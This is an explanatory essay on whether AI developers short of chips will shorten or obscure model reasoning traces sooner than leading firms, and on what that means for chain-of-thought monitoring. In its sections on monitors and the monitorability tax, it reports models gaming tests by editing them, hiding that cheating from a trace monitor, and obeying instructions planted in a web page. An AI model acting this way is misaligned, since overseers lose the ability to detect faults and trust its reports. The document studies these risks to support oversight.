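# Inference costs and compressed reasoning at smaller AI developers

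## What reasoning text costs and what it is good for

A reasoning model is a language model that writes intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. The trace may contain a first attempt at a maths problem, a correction and a check, or a guess about where a bug is and a plan for fixing it. The trace costs money to generate, but it is also one of the few places where an overseer can look for the reasons behind the model's behaviour. One worry in AI safety is that organisations with little computing power may shorten or drop the trace sooner than the leading firms do, making reasoning harder to read across the field whatever the leading firms choose.

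### Why length costs money

A language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a small unit of text, such as a word, a number or a punctuation mark (*Models & Pricing*, the price page of the Chinese developer DeepSeek). For each token, the model runs its whole calculation through a fixed number of layers, adds the token to the text, and repeats the process.

A model's fixed number of layers limits how many steps in a row it can perform in one run. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that in the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only through the written text. A long enough chain of steps therefore has to pass through the text. The text serves as memory, as paper does in long division, and the model can't produce it all at once because each token depends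 on the ones before it.

Developers charge for this text. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers, puts the reasoning behind a single response at anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. OpenAI bills them as output even though customers never see the raw trace and get at most a summary. In the guide's sample record, 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens are reasoning. The cost of a response is:

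cost = (input tokens × input price) + ((reasoning tokens + answer tokens) × output price)

Suppose output costs $2 per million tokens and a developer's model gives a million answers. Shortening each reasoning trace from 3,000 tokens to 300 cuts the cost of the reasoning from $6,000 to $600. The total bill falls by less than a factor of ten, because the prompts and the answers themselves cost the same either way.

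The saving from a shorter reasoning trace depends on the request. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, gives an example with 500 fresh input tokens, 2,000 cached input tokens, 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* listed its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, at $10 per million input tokens, $1 per million cached input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. With reasoning billed as output, the request costs 17.2 cents, of which 15 cents is for the trace. With a 300-token trace, it would cost 3.7 cents.

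A developer can make a task cheaper without lowering its prices per token if its model uses fewer tokens. Exame's *DeepSeek atualiza IA com promessa de respostas mais rápidas* (2026) reports that DeepSeek kept the old rates per token when it updated its V4.1-Flash model in October 2026, and promised savings from using fewer tokens per task. Token efficiency is the usual term for how few tokens a model uses to reach a given level of accuracy.

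Models can differ greatly in how many tokens they use to reach similar accuracy. *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared models on maths problems and found that DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 25,492 tokens at 43.5% accuracy, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on its low-effort setting averaged 5,003 at 41.5%. Both models are now out of date, and Du and colleagues deliberately picked problems on which token counts varied a lot, so the fivefold gap probably overstates the usual difference. Smaller models within one family also wrote longer traces than larger ones on the same problems, sometimes enough to make the smaller model more expensive despite its lower price per token.

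### When the number of chips is fixed

A customer sees a shorter trace as a smaller bill. A developer with a fixed number of chips sees it as capacity. Suppose, again for illustration, that its chips can generate 3 billion tokens a day. Counting only the traces, that is enough for a million answers at 3,000 tokens each, or ten million at 300. The developer spends about as much as before and serves nine million more requests. (If nobody wants those nine million answers, the saving is worth little until the developer gives up some chips.)

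The scarce resource in inference is time on the chip, and electricity is a smaller expense than one might expect. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, estimated that hardware matching the output of one high-end workstation card cost roughly $24,000 to $34,000, while the power to run it cost $500 to $1,700 a year.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a simple model of where that time goes. For short texts on a single chip:

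time per token = the larger of (p × N ÷ B) and (2 × N × b ÷ C)

N is the number of parameters in the model, p the number of bytes per parameter, B the bytes per second the chip can read from memory, C the arithmetic operations it can do per second, and b the number of requests it handles together. The left-hand quantity is the time needed to read the model from memory, which happens once per step regardless of the number of requests. The right-hand quantity is the time needed for the arithmetic, which grows with every added request.

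Suppose a model has 8 billion parameters at two bytes each and runs on a chip that reads 3 trillion bytes and does 1,000 trillion operations a second. Reading the model takes about 5.3 milliseconds and happens for each token, so a 3,000-token trace delays the answer by 16 seconds and a 300-token trace by 1.6. The chip can handle around 330 requests together before arithmetic takes longer than reading. Up to that point each extra request adds almost no time, so anyone serving a model wants to run many requests at once.

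Long traces limit how many requests a chip can run together. For each request in progress, the chip stores intermediate results for every token so far in a key-value cache, which grows with the trace and can fill the chip's memory. When Yang and Armour let four models write up to 128,000 tokens, the number of requests running at once fell to between 19% and 37% of its starting level, and tokens near the end took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as those in the first 8,000. A 3,000-token trace is too short to show much of this effect. But for a model that works through tens of thousands of tokens, shortening the trace should reduce energy use by a larger percentage than it reduces the token count.

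DeepSeek's prices suggest how tight capacity can get. It charges twice as much during peak hours, roughly the working day in Beijing, as it does off-peak. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026) compares the scheme to electricity markets, and DeepSeek (2026), announcing V4.1-Flash, said the purpose was to balance demand.

Developers can also cut inference costs without changing the reasoning trace. DeepSeek reported that V4.1-Flash uses a quarter as much fast memory for the key-value cache as its predecessor. Yang and Armour found that storing a model's parameters at lower precision cut energy use by about a quarter with no measurable loss in score. But the trace is still a tempting place to cut. Across 44 comparisons using the same model on the same hardware, turning reasoning on multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average and raised the score by a median of 4.5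 points. The score fell in eight of the comparisons, partly because limits on output length cut traces off before the answer.

Yang and Armour found that token counts put 18–24% of pairs of models in the wrong order for energy use. Token counts are a reasonable way to compare one model's cost in two settings, but they are much less reliable for comparing the costs of different models.

### What overseers look for

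A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system, often another language model, that reads reasoning traces and flags suspicious ones for blocking or review. Korbak and colleagues list cases in which this has worked. Models that exploited a flaw in their training environment wrote "Let's hack" in their traces, and a model that followed instructions planted on a web page wrote that it was transferring money because the website told it to. A reviewer who saw only the actions might have missed the reasons for them.

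Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why such things turn up in the text. On hard tasks, the model needs the trace as working memory, so at least some of its reasoning has to appear there. On easier tasks, the model may not need the trace but tends to write out its reasoning anyway. Developers trying to save tokens will lose accuracy if they remove text the model needs. The text it doesn't need looks like waste to them, but may contain some of what a monitor catches.

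Reading a trace is useful only if the trace has certain properties, and people often confuse three of them. Legibility is how well a human or another model can follow the trace. Monitorability is how well a monitor reading the trace can detect a given property of the model's behaviour, such as an outside influence on its answer. Faithfulness is how well the trace reflects what determines the model's answers.

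An expense claim shows the difference between them. An employee books a hotel for a work trip because it earns her loyalty points, and she has to file a note explaining her choice. An auditor reads the note to find out whether personal perks influenced the booking.

If she writes in plain English that the hotel was near the client and within budget, the note is legible but unfaithful, and the auditor can't detect the perk from it. If she writes the true reason in a private shorthand, the note is faithful but illegible, and the auditor learns nothing unless somebody can decode it. If she writes that she liked the breakfast, but adds her loyalty number at the bottom out of habit, the stated reason is false. The note is still monitorable for the auditor's purpose, because the number is enough to detect the perk.

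Researchers measure the faithfulness and monitorability of reasoning traces in different ways. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tests faithfulness by having a second model predict how the first will answer a related question, with and without the first model's trace. A faithful trace should improve the prediction. To test monitorability, the paper introduces something that changes the model's answer and checks whether a monitor can detect the influence from the trace alone. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores a trace's legibility and its coverage, meaning whether it contains all the reasoning the model needed for its output. It uses a human reader as the standard, on the view that this gives a lower bound on what monitors in general could do.

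A good result on one measure doesn't carry over to another. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) makes this its main argument. It describes cases in which a monitor caught the behaviour even though seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind it, and nobody could confirm that the reasoning traces were faithful.

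### Four things that "compression" can mean

People use "compression" for any change that makes traces shorter. The term covers at least four kinds of change, which affect oversight very differently.

The mildest form of compression is cutting repetition. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) surveys work on overthinking, in which a model writes long, redundant traces even for trivial questions. One measure it describes is the share of tokens the model has used when it first reaches the correct answer. The measure is based on the observation that the first attempt is usually right and later checking adds little. If the employee's note mentions the budget three times, she can delete two of the mentions and the auditor loses nothing. The risk is cutting a round of checking that looks like repetition but is where the model changes its approach.

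Terser language keeps every step but uses fewer words for each. The hotel note becomes "nr client, in budget, pts". This makes the trace less legible, but how much less depends on the reader, since a monitor familiar with the abbreviations may follow a trace that most people can't. If the language gets terse enough, it turns into the private shorthand.

Omitted steps are harder to notice. When the employee leaves out the line about the points, the remaining sentences are still clear, so legibility can stay high while coverage falls. Korbak and colleagues warn that a length penalty, a term in the training reward that favours shorter responses, might cause a model to skip important steps in this way. Switching reasoning off altogether is the extreme case. Hard tasks offer some protection, because a model that loses its working memory also loses accuracy, but easy tasks may offer none.

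The last kind moves reasoning out of text. The employee decides in her head and files only the booking. Researchers have built models that carry more of their intermediate computation in internal vectors, which is called latent reasoning. Korbak and colleagues note that such models might not need to put any of their reasoning into words. The need for accuracy on hard tasks would then no longer protect written reasoning, because the model could still do the work without it. An overseer would need tools for reading the vectors.

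A token count doesn't distinguish between these changes. A 60% cut might remove only repetition, or it might also remove the one step a monitor needed. Hiding the trace from customers, as OpenAI does, is different because the full text still exists, the customer still pays for it, and OpenAI can still read it. How different methods of training models to write less affect oversight is a question for experiment.

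### Who the "poorer" organisations are

People who worry about poorer organisations also tend to treat three groups as one. A compute-poor developer is much more limited than the leading firms in what it can train or serve, because it has less access to chips. An open-weight developer publishes its model's parameters, so anyone can download, run and retrain the model. A cost-sensitive deployer runs a model in a product and may never have trained one.

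Open-weight developers are often not small at all. Zhu and Li's 2025 list of models that adjust how much they reason includes open-weight ones from Alibaba, Tencent and Nvidia, and Nvidia designs the chips everybody else is trying to buy. The open-weight models that Yang and Armour tested include Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Publishing weights is a decision about distribution, and it says little about how much compute a firm has. (A rich firm can still be short of chips, so size doesn't settle the matter either.)

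A deployer that builds a product on an OpenAI model can lower the thinking budget, the setting that controls how much the model reasons before answering. Some models accept "none". The change takes one line of code and no training. Companies that host open-weight models for others compete on price, and outside hosts have undercut DeepSeek's own service in the past, according to Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever*.

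The groups overlap. DeepSeek, for example, publishes its weights and serves its models at scale, and its peak pricing suggests that it runs short of capacity during working hours. If an outside host switched off reasoning in a DeepSeek model to save money, that would be evidence about deployers, not evidence that DeepSeek had trained the model to reason less legibly.

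## The argument that poorer developers will compress reasoning first

The worry about poorer developers breaks down into six steps:

1. Reasoning tokens make up a large share of the cost of serving a model.
2. Scarce chips make each of those tokens dearer to a compute-poor developer than to a leading firm.
3. Compute-poor developers compete on price, so they can't simply pass the cost on to customers.
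4. They gain less from monitoring their models' reasoning, and outsiders scrutinise them less.
5. They therefore compress reasoning sooner than the leading firms do.
6. The leading firms then have to follow or lose customers.

Nobody seems to have published all six points as a single argument about smaller developers, so one has to piece it together from work on other questions. The point about cost comes from *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, in which Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI list the expense of tokens among the incentives to interfere with reasoning traces. They warn that a penalty on long traces could push reasoning into the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes on the way to each token. They also say they had not yet found shorter traces to be a problem.

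The claims about scarce chips and low prices rest on reporting about Chinese AI firms. The claim about monitoring and scrutiny is an inference, mostly from where safety researchers direct their advice. The conclusion that poorer developers will compress reasoning first is supposed to follow from the preceding claims.

The last step is a coordination argument. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a report by Delaney, Guest and Araujo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that everyone might benefit if all developers kept reasoning monitorable, but that each may give it up for fear of losing out to the others. The argument is about AI developers in general, and the report is mainly concerned with architectures built for latent reasoning, which might perform as well at lower cost.

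Shortening a written trace is a smaller step than adopting such an architecture. A developer can do it gradually and can probably undo it by retraining the same model. This makes it easier to match a rival's compression and to reverse that decision later.

### The monitorability tax

The more a developer gives up by keeping its models' reasoning monitorable, the more tempting compression is. Baker and colleagues called this sacrifice the "monitorability tax" in 2025, citing a 2022 OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions.

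Baker and colleagues trained a model on coding tasks in which it could cheat by editing the tests, and rewarded it only if it passed the tests without alerting a monitor that read its trace. The model cheated less and solved more tasks honestly than one trained without the monitor. But it still cheated fairly often, and the monitor caught almost none of its cheating, compared with nearly all of the other model's. A developer that wants to keep its monitor useful therefore has to forgo the improvement in performance, which is one part of the tax. Baker and colleagues also count more expensive inference as part of it.

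OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested the idea more narrowly. OpenAI trained a family of models of different sizes and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. A small model that reasoned for longer could match a large model that reasoned briefly. The small model was easier to monitor but used more compute. Using that extra compute on the large model would have made it slightly more capable, and this lost capability is another way to express the monitorability tax. The results are suggestive at best, because OpenAI trained each model only once and did not compare waiting times.

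This form of the tax requires more chips, which are what a compute-poor developer is shortest of. But a developer that can't afford to train a very large model may already be running a smaller one for longer. If OpenAI's result holds elsewhere, that developer's reasoning is already easier to monitor.

The tax may also fall over time. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that substantially restored monitorability in test models that had lost it through compression. A developer could in principle compress reasoning first and restore monitorability afterwards. But this takes more training, and customers may never notice the result, so a developer short of chips has a reason to skip it.

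### When one firm can hold out

An example with invented numbers shows how the tax and the fear of losing customers interact. Suppose a large firm and a small firm sell similar models. Leaving their reasoning traces aside, the large firm makes a yearly profit of $100 million and the small one $40 million.

Readable traces help the large firm catch faults and satisfy regulators, which makes them worth $25 million a year to it. They are worth $5 million a year to the small firm. A firm that compresses loses this value. If it compresses alone, it saves on chips ($10 million for the large firm, $30 million for the small one) and wins customers from its rival by charging slightly less. If both compress, neither wins customers, and competition forces them to pass the whole saving on to buyers.

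The table gives each firm's yearly profit in millions of dollars, with the large firm first. The customers who switch are worth $10 million in one column and $30 million in the other.

| Large firm | Small firm | Few customers switch ($10m) | Many customers switch ($30m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps traces | Keeps traces | 125, 45 | 125, 45 |
| Keeps traces | Compresses | 115, 80 | 95, 100 |
| Compresses | Keeps traces | 120, 35 | 140, 15 |
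| Compresses | Compresses | 100, 40 | 100, 40 |

The small firm makes more money by compressing, whatever the large firm does. The large firm's best choice depends on how many customers would leave if it held out. If few would, it makes $115 million by holding out and $100 million by following, so it holds out. If many would, it makes only $95 million by holding out, so it follows. Both firms then make less than if neither had compressed, which is the situation Delaney and colleagues worry about.

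With these numbers, the large firm starts compressing its reasoning too once the customers it stands to lose are worth more than $25 million, the value of readable traces to it. Below that point, the small firm can compress for years without the large firm doing the same.

Persuading the small firm to hold back is harder. In the column where many customers switch, it gains only $5 million if both firms show restraint instead of both compressing, but it could make an extra $55 million by breaking a deal that the large firm honoured. (Agreements and disclosure rules would have to change these figures to work.)

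### How scarce the chips are

There is good evidence that Chinese developers are short of compute. When DeepSeek released its V4 models in April 2026, it blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity" for the price of the larger model, V4-Pro, which cost up to 12 times as much as V4-Flash. Baptista, reporting for Reuters, adds that the same constraints limited how much V4-Pro service DeepSeek could offer. According to the South China Morning Post, DeepSeek expected the problem to last until Huawei shipped its new Ascend chips in quantity later in the year.

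The shortage goes beyond DeepSeek. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) puts China's spending on AI infrastructure this year at $139 billion, against about $800 billion for data centres in the United States. It attributes a fall in Tencent's investment in 2025 to difficulty obtaining AI chips. Chinese firms are also short of money, and Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent 16 billion yuan more than their businesses brought in during the first half of 2026. The American giants' spare cash has also shrunk sharply, but they have borrowed heavily in the bond market to make up for it, which Chinese firms have not yet done.

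Meanwhile, each request uses more tokens. The Business Times' *The AI token takeover in China* quotes Li Boxun, chief technology officer of the computing firm Infinigence AI, as saying that an average exchange grew to about 10,000 tokens as reasoning models spread and has passed 50,000 this year. He doesn't separate reasoning tokens from other tokens, and AI agents working through long tasks also read a lot of text. Still, these conditions should make shorter reasoning traces attractive.

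It is unclear how long the chip shortages will last. TrendForce, a market research firm, relays one report that production capacity is the main bottleneck for Chinese AI chips, and another that Huawei plans to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, twice as many as in 2025. Rhodium Group expects shipments of Nvidia's H200 chip, which began in August, to help too, but warns that political tension could cut them off. If scarcity drives compression, the pressure should ease as the chips arrive, unless demand grows just as fast.

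All of this evidence comes from China. European developers don't face the same American export controls, so a shortage in Europe would have to come from a lack of money or local capacity, and the Chinese figures don't show how large it would be.

Even in China, a chip shortage doesn't automatically give a developer a reason to shorten reasoning traces, because developers sell tokens. *The Price of Intelligence* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) cites a report that DeepSeek's gross margin on sales to programmers was 82.9% in the first seven months of the year. At that margin, DeepSeek spends about 17 cents to generate a dollar's worth of reasoning tokens, so if it cut those tokens and nothing else changed, it would save about 17 cents and lose a dollar of revenue.

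For a developer that charges by the token, shortening reasoning traces is profitable only if another customer uses the freed capacity or if cheaper answers bring in new business. That is likely during DeepSeek's peak hours, but off-peak a shorter trace mostly reduces revenue. A developer that charges a flat subscription has a more constant incentive to shorten traces, since each token adds to its costs without increasing what the customer is charged.

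### How hard developers compete on price

Chinese models are much cheaper than American ones. In April, a million output tokens cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4-Pro and $4 from Kimi, made by the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, compared with $30 at OpenAI and $25 at Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). In June, Jiang (2026) reported in *AI for less* that a price war in China was deepening and that analysts expected further cuts. CTB with Zhou Zhou report price cuts of up to 99% at Xiaomi and up to 97.5% on DeepSeek models that Tencent hosts.

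But prices have also gone up, sometimes at the same companies. In August, *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization* (Chen, 2026) reported that Chinese developers were beginning to move away from aggressive price competition. That month DeepSeek raised V4-Pro's output price from 6 yuan per million tokens to 27 at peak hours and 13.5 off-peak (*DeepSeek raises API prices amid push for healthier commercialization*, Global Times, 2026). A Chinese government research institute found that average domestic prices had nearly doubled since late 2025 (*China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom*, Global Times, 2026). Typical foreign models still cost 8.7 times as much.

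Chinese developers undercut American ones, but the claim that they can't pass costs on to customers looks wrong. A developer that is short of chips can ration them by raising prices, without changing its models. Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, raised its prices by 83% in the first quarter of 2026, and calls to its models still more than quadrupled, according to The Business Times. But higher prices per token also give customers more reason to want fewer tokens, which puts some pressure on developers to compress reasoning.

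Not all of these developers compete on price, either. Moonshot AI puts performance first, according to CTB with Zhou Zhou. Its K3 model uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, and a test by an Nvidia distributor implies that renting the hardware to read a million tokens and write a million more would cost around $17.70. Moonshot's own costs are certainly different. At that cost, Moonshot would save a lot if K3 wrote less, but it would also risk the accuracy its customers are paying for.

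The fear of losing customers has better support. OpenAI cut the price of one of its cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80% this summer, and Anthropic dropped a planned price rise for Sonnet 5. The Business Times' *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* presents both decisions as responses to Chinese competition. It also reports that in the month to August, eight of the ten models with the most traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were Chinese.

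But Chinese models took the largest share of spending on OpenRouter in only seven of nearly 30 task categories. Customers seem to have moved their bulk work to Chinese models and kept paying American firms for much of the rest. In the payoff table, a leading firm might face the right-hand column for its cheap models and the left-hand column for its best ones. It could then compress reasoning in only the cheap models.

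Executives also give different accounts of how much price matters to customers. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said that even doubling prices would have little effect on his customers' token use, according to Global Times. Jia Anya, who heads a family of AI agent products at the Chinese firm SenseTime, told the Chinese magazine Caixin that business customers are very sensitive to price increases of 20% to 30%. Liang's customers already pay very little, which may explain part of the difference. His remark also doesn't show whether customers of a much more expensive American firm would stay.

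A price cut is not evidence of compressed reasoning. OpenAI could have paid for its 80% cut with a lower profit margin, better software or a more efficient model.

### Whether poorer developers gain less from monitoring

Safety researchers mostly address the leading firms. Korbak and colleagues direct their advice on preserving monitorability to frontier developers, those building the most capable models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, does the same in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). It wants these developers to test their models' monitorability and publish the results. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* audits disclosures only from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) concentrates on models near the frontier.

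A smaller developer that compressed its model's reasoning would therefore break fewer public expectations. But outsiders can sometimes examine a smaller developer's reasoning traces more easily. OpenAI needed models with fully readable traces to compare with its own, and two of the three it chose were a small DeepSeek model and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Unlike OpenAI's customers, anyone who runs an open-weight model can read everything it writes, and could notice if the next version wrote less.

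Poorer developers also probably gain at least as much from monitoring as richer ones. Baker and colleagues used their monitor to find faults in OpenAI's training. The model had learned two tricks for passing coding tests without doing the work, and these spread to nearly every training environment. A monitor that read the reasoning traces as well as the actions caught 95% of the cases, while one that saw only the actions caught 60%. OpenAI could then fix the bugs that made the tricks possible.

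Any developer that trains a model this way can waste compute by rewarding it for cheating, and the waste hurts a developer with few chips most. The monitor was an ordinary language model weaker than the model it monitored, so the method doesn't require a large safety team. But the benefit comes during training, so a developer could keep long traces until training was nearly finished, use them to find bugs, and then shorten them for release.

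### Whether poverty speeds compression up

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that poorer developers will compress reasoning sooner. They have a stronger motive to save on each token, but training a model to be brief takes compute and skilled people, and having fewer customers doesn't make that training cheaper.

Suppose, with invented numbers again, that training a model to use 300 reasoning tokens instead of 3,000 costs $500,000, and that tokens cost $2 per million to generate. Each answer then becomes about half a cent cheaper, so the developer recovers the training cost after roughly 93 million answers. That takes three months for a firm that serves a million answers a day and less than two days for one that serves 50 million. Even if scarce chips made each token worth three times as much to the smaller firm, it would still need a month.

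The smaller firm also has to divert chips to this training from other uses, such as serving customers or making the model more capable. Jia told Caixin that model companies in the Chinese market concentrate on performance and may not have the resources to work on lowering inference costs. Her remark is only modest support for the argument, because she was talking about inference costs in general and SenseTime competes in this market.

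Skill matters because a careless length penalty can make a model worse. The developer has to find out how much text it can remove before accuracy falls, which may take several training runs. A leading firm can afford more failed attempts.

The extra cost might be small. A developer can add a length penalty to training it already planned to do. The model writes out traces during that training too, so shorter traces would make the later stages cheaper. A developer can also use published methods. If $50,000 were enough in the example above, the smaller firm would recover its money in nine days, and its disadvantage would hardly matter.

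Developers can also cut inference costs without compressing reasoning. According to TrendForce, V4's method of attention, the step in which a model looks back over earlier text, reduces both computation and memory use. Like the smaller key-value cache in V4.1-Flash, this makes long traces cheaper to produce, so DeepSeek would save less by shortening them. With V4-Pro, DeepSeek (2026) also introduced low, high and maximum levels of reasoning effort, which let customers partly decide how long the model reasons. A deployer can choose the low setting without paying for training, so lack of money is likely to shorten reasoning faster among deployers than among developers.

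## The opposing argument that leading firms compress first

In mid-2025, models from poorer developers used more tokens than models from the leading firms, the opposite of what we would expect if scarce chips made developers shorten reasoning traces. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, published that August, reports that open-weight models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens on similar tasks as closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. Closed models had also become briefer from one version to the next, while DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen models had become wordier.

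These figures suggest that leading firms compress reasoning before poorer developers do, contrary to the worry that poorer developers will compress first. A leading firm has the researchers to train a model to be brief and enough customers to recover the cost quickly. Poorer developers spend what they have on getting answers right and leave the reasoning traces long.

### Counting hidden tokens

Most closed developers hide their models' raw traces so that competitors can't train on them. Nous Research, which develops open-weight models itself, therefore counted the tokens customers are billed for, which include both trace and answer, and also compared that count with the number of characters customers could see. Open-weight models returned 3 to 3.4 characters per billed token, which is normal for text, so nothing was missing. OpenAI's models and most of Anthropic's returned about 0.3, so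 customers never saw roughly nine-tenths of the text they paid for. Customers can work out the length of a hidden trace from the bill, but not what kind of compression produced it.

The test had three types of task. Five knowledge questions, such as the capital of Australia, needed no reasoning, so a long trace was a waste. Six maths problems came from AIME, an American competition for school students, two of them with altered numbers. The rest were logic puzzles, including the Monty Hall problem (whether to switch doors on a game show) and a version with the opposite answer. Each model answered every question five times.

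The gap in token use was widest on knowledge questions, which need little reasoning. Most open-weight models used about four times as many tokens on these as the most economical closed models, and the Magistral models, from the French developer Mistral, used up to ten times as many. On maths and logic, the average gap was less than twofold. At July 2025 prices, closed models' lower token use on knowledge questions often offset their higher price per token, so an open-weight model could cost as much per answer.

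Nous Research suggests that closed developers were cutting their costs and that open-weight developers were aiming for high benchmark scores, but it has no direct evidence of their motives. The claim that closed models' outputs were getting shorter also doesn't describe the whole industry at the time, since Du and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that reasoning models' outputs were growing about fivefold a year.

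Two open-weight models were exceptions to the pattern. Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B used fewer tokens on maths than most closed models, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used the fewest of any model on the knowledge questions. Both developers are rich, so the case for a reversed order gets stronger if the models are sorted by their developers' wealth instead of by whether the weights are public. Alibaba still doesn't fit, because it is a large company and its models' outputs were growing longer.

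### What a shorter trace looks like

OpenAI published gpt-oss with its reasoning traces visible, so Nous Research could compare them with those of DeepSeek-R1-0528, an open-weight model from May 2025. When asked which continent Brazil is on, the DeepSeek model gave the answer in its trace, double-checked it, and discussed whether the user was doing a school assignment and whether to mention the southern hemisphere. The OpenAI model restated the question and wrote "South America".

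The two models also solved a problem about six apple trees whose apple counts form an arithmetic sequence. The largest count is twice the smallest, the total is 990, and the task is to find the largest count, which is 220. DeepSeek-R1-0528 averaged 3,104 reasoning tokens on this problem, nearly twelve times gpt-oss-120b's average of 268.

The OpenAI model's shorter trace drops small words, uses almost no formatting and abbreviates conditions, as in "max = 2 * min". The model checked its answer once and stopped, while the DeepSeek model wrote out each equation in full, sometimes twice, and continued for about thirty lines after reaching 220. Anyone who knows some algebra can follow the OpenAI trace, so in this case a very large cut in length did little damage to legibility.

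It is harder to tell how the cut affected monitorability. Most of the missing text was repetition, but the DeepSeek trace also included a guess about who was asking, which the OpenAI trace lacks. Such a guess might matter if the question were about explosives, though it doesn't for a question about Brazil.

The twelvefold gap may also be an overestimate. Nous Research set every model to high reasoning effort, but it wasn't sure how the service running gpt-oss interpreted the setting. If gpt-oss ran at lower effort, part of the gap comes from the setting rather than from OpenAI's training.

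### The dialect in OpenAI's traces

OpenAI has also produced traces that people can barely read. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published traces from o3, one of OpenAI's earlier reasoning models. One contained the phrase "glean disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes this dialect, which people online have named "Thinkish". "Watchers" seems to mean human overseers and "fudge" seems to mean sabotage. Other words change meaning with context, and some combinations cannot be interpreted at all.

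The essay also compares developers' reasoning traces. Anthropic's and Google's remained largely in plain English, and DeepSeek's sometimes switched to Chinese in the middle of a proof, but those from OpenAI's o3 had drifted furthest and were the least legible. OpenAI is one of the richest developers in the world, so having plenty of chips clearly didn't keep its traces legible.

It is much less clear whether OpenAI's wish to save tokens caused the dialect. According to the essay, training does little to keep the wording close to ordinary English, because the model's answer is just as correct whether or not a person can follow the trace. The essay also lists token costs among the pressures on traces, but a model that writes "disclaim" twice in a row isn't saving tokens. The dialect looks more like the result of training that ignored readability than of training for brevity, and gpt-oss shows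 that the same firm could make a model both brief and readable.

The reasoning of OpenAI's models also seems to have become legible again. The essay reports that GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each became easier to read, and suggests that OpenAI did this on purpose. Outsiders can't check this through ordinary use, because OpenAI shows customers only summaries. If the essay is right, a leading firm let legibility decline and then restored it, which is a better outcome than either side of the argument describes. A poorer developer might not be able to spare the staff and compute to do the same.

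### How tokens can replace a bigger model

It seems odd that a developer short of chips would let its models ramble. One explanation is that longer reasoning can partly make up for a smaller model or weaker training. The arithmetic needed to generate an answer is roughly:

operations per answer = 2 × N × T

A model performs about two operations per token for each parameter it uses. A model that uses 100 billion parameters and writes 1,000 tokens therefore needs about 200 trillion operations per answer, and so does one that uses 25 billion and writes 4,000. But training the smaller model on the same amount of text takes only about a quarter as much computation. If the extra tokens bring its accuracy up to the larger model's, the developer avoids most of the training cost.

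A benchmark has a few hundred or a few thousand questions, so long traces add little to the cost of getting a good score. Most benchmarks also rank models by accuracy without counting tokens. Customers then pay for the extra tokens on every request, which suits a developer with a high margin and spare capacity.

Du and colleagues found that smaller models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family wrote more than larger ones. *Tokens are Not to Be Multiplied without Necessity* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) gives figures from an earlier version of the benchmark. The Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters averaged 6,478 tokens on maths at 72% accuracy, and the one with 32 billion averaged 4,798 at 76.5%. The 235-billion-parameter model was more accurate, at 81.5%, but used almost exactly as many tokens as the 32-billion one, so increasing a model's size seems to reduce token use only up to a point.

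Rich firms also accept higher token use in their cheaper models. In the later version of the benchmark, Du and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3 Flash reached 71% accuracy with 36,212 tokens, while the larger Gemini 3 Pro reached 72% with 20,154.

Using a smaller model can also raise costs. Du and colleagues compared two small models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The 7-billion-parameter model generated an average of 41,415 tokens per question, while the 14-billion-parameter model generated 13,211. The smaller model cost half as much per token but 57% more per question, and it was less accurate.

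Model size can't be the whole explanation, because the best open-weight models are very large. *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists the three leaders as of April. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro each have a trillion parameters, and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion. These models use only 32 to 49 billion parameters per token, and the leading closed firms don't publish comparable figures, so the closed models may use more. They may also simply be better trained.

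### How far the early comparisons hold up

The early evidence is limited. Five trivial questions and six maths problems can't represent everything people ask a model. Nous Research also left out harder problems on which some models would have exceeded its 30,000-token limit, and those are the problems where the reasoning trace matters most. All the models tested are now out of date.

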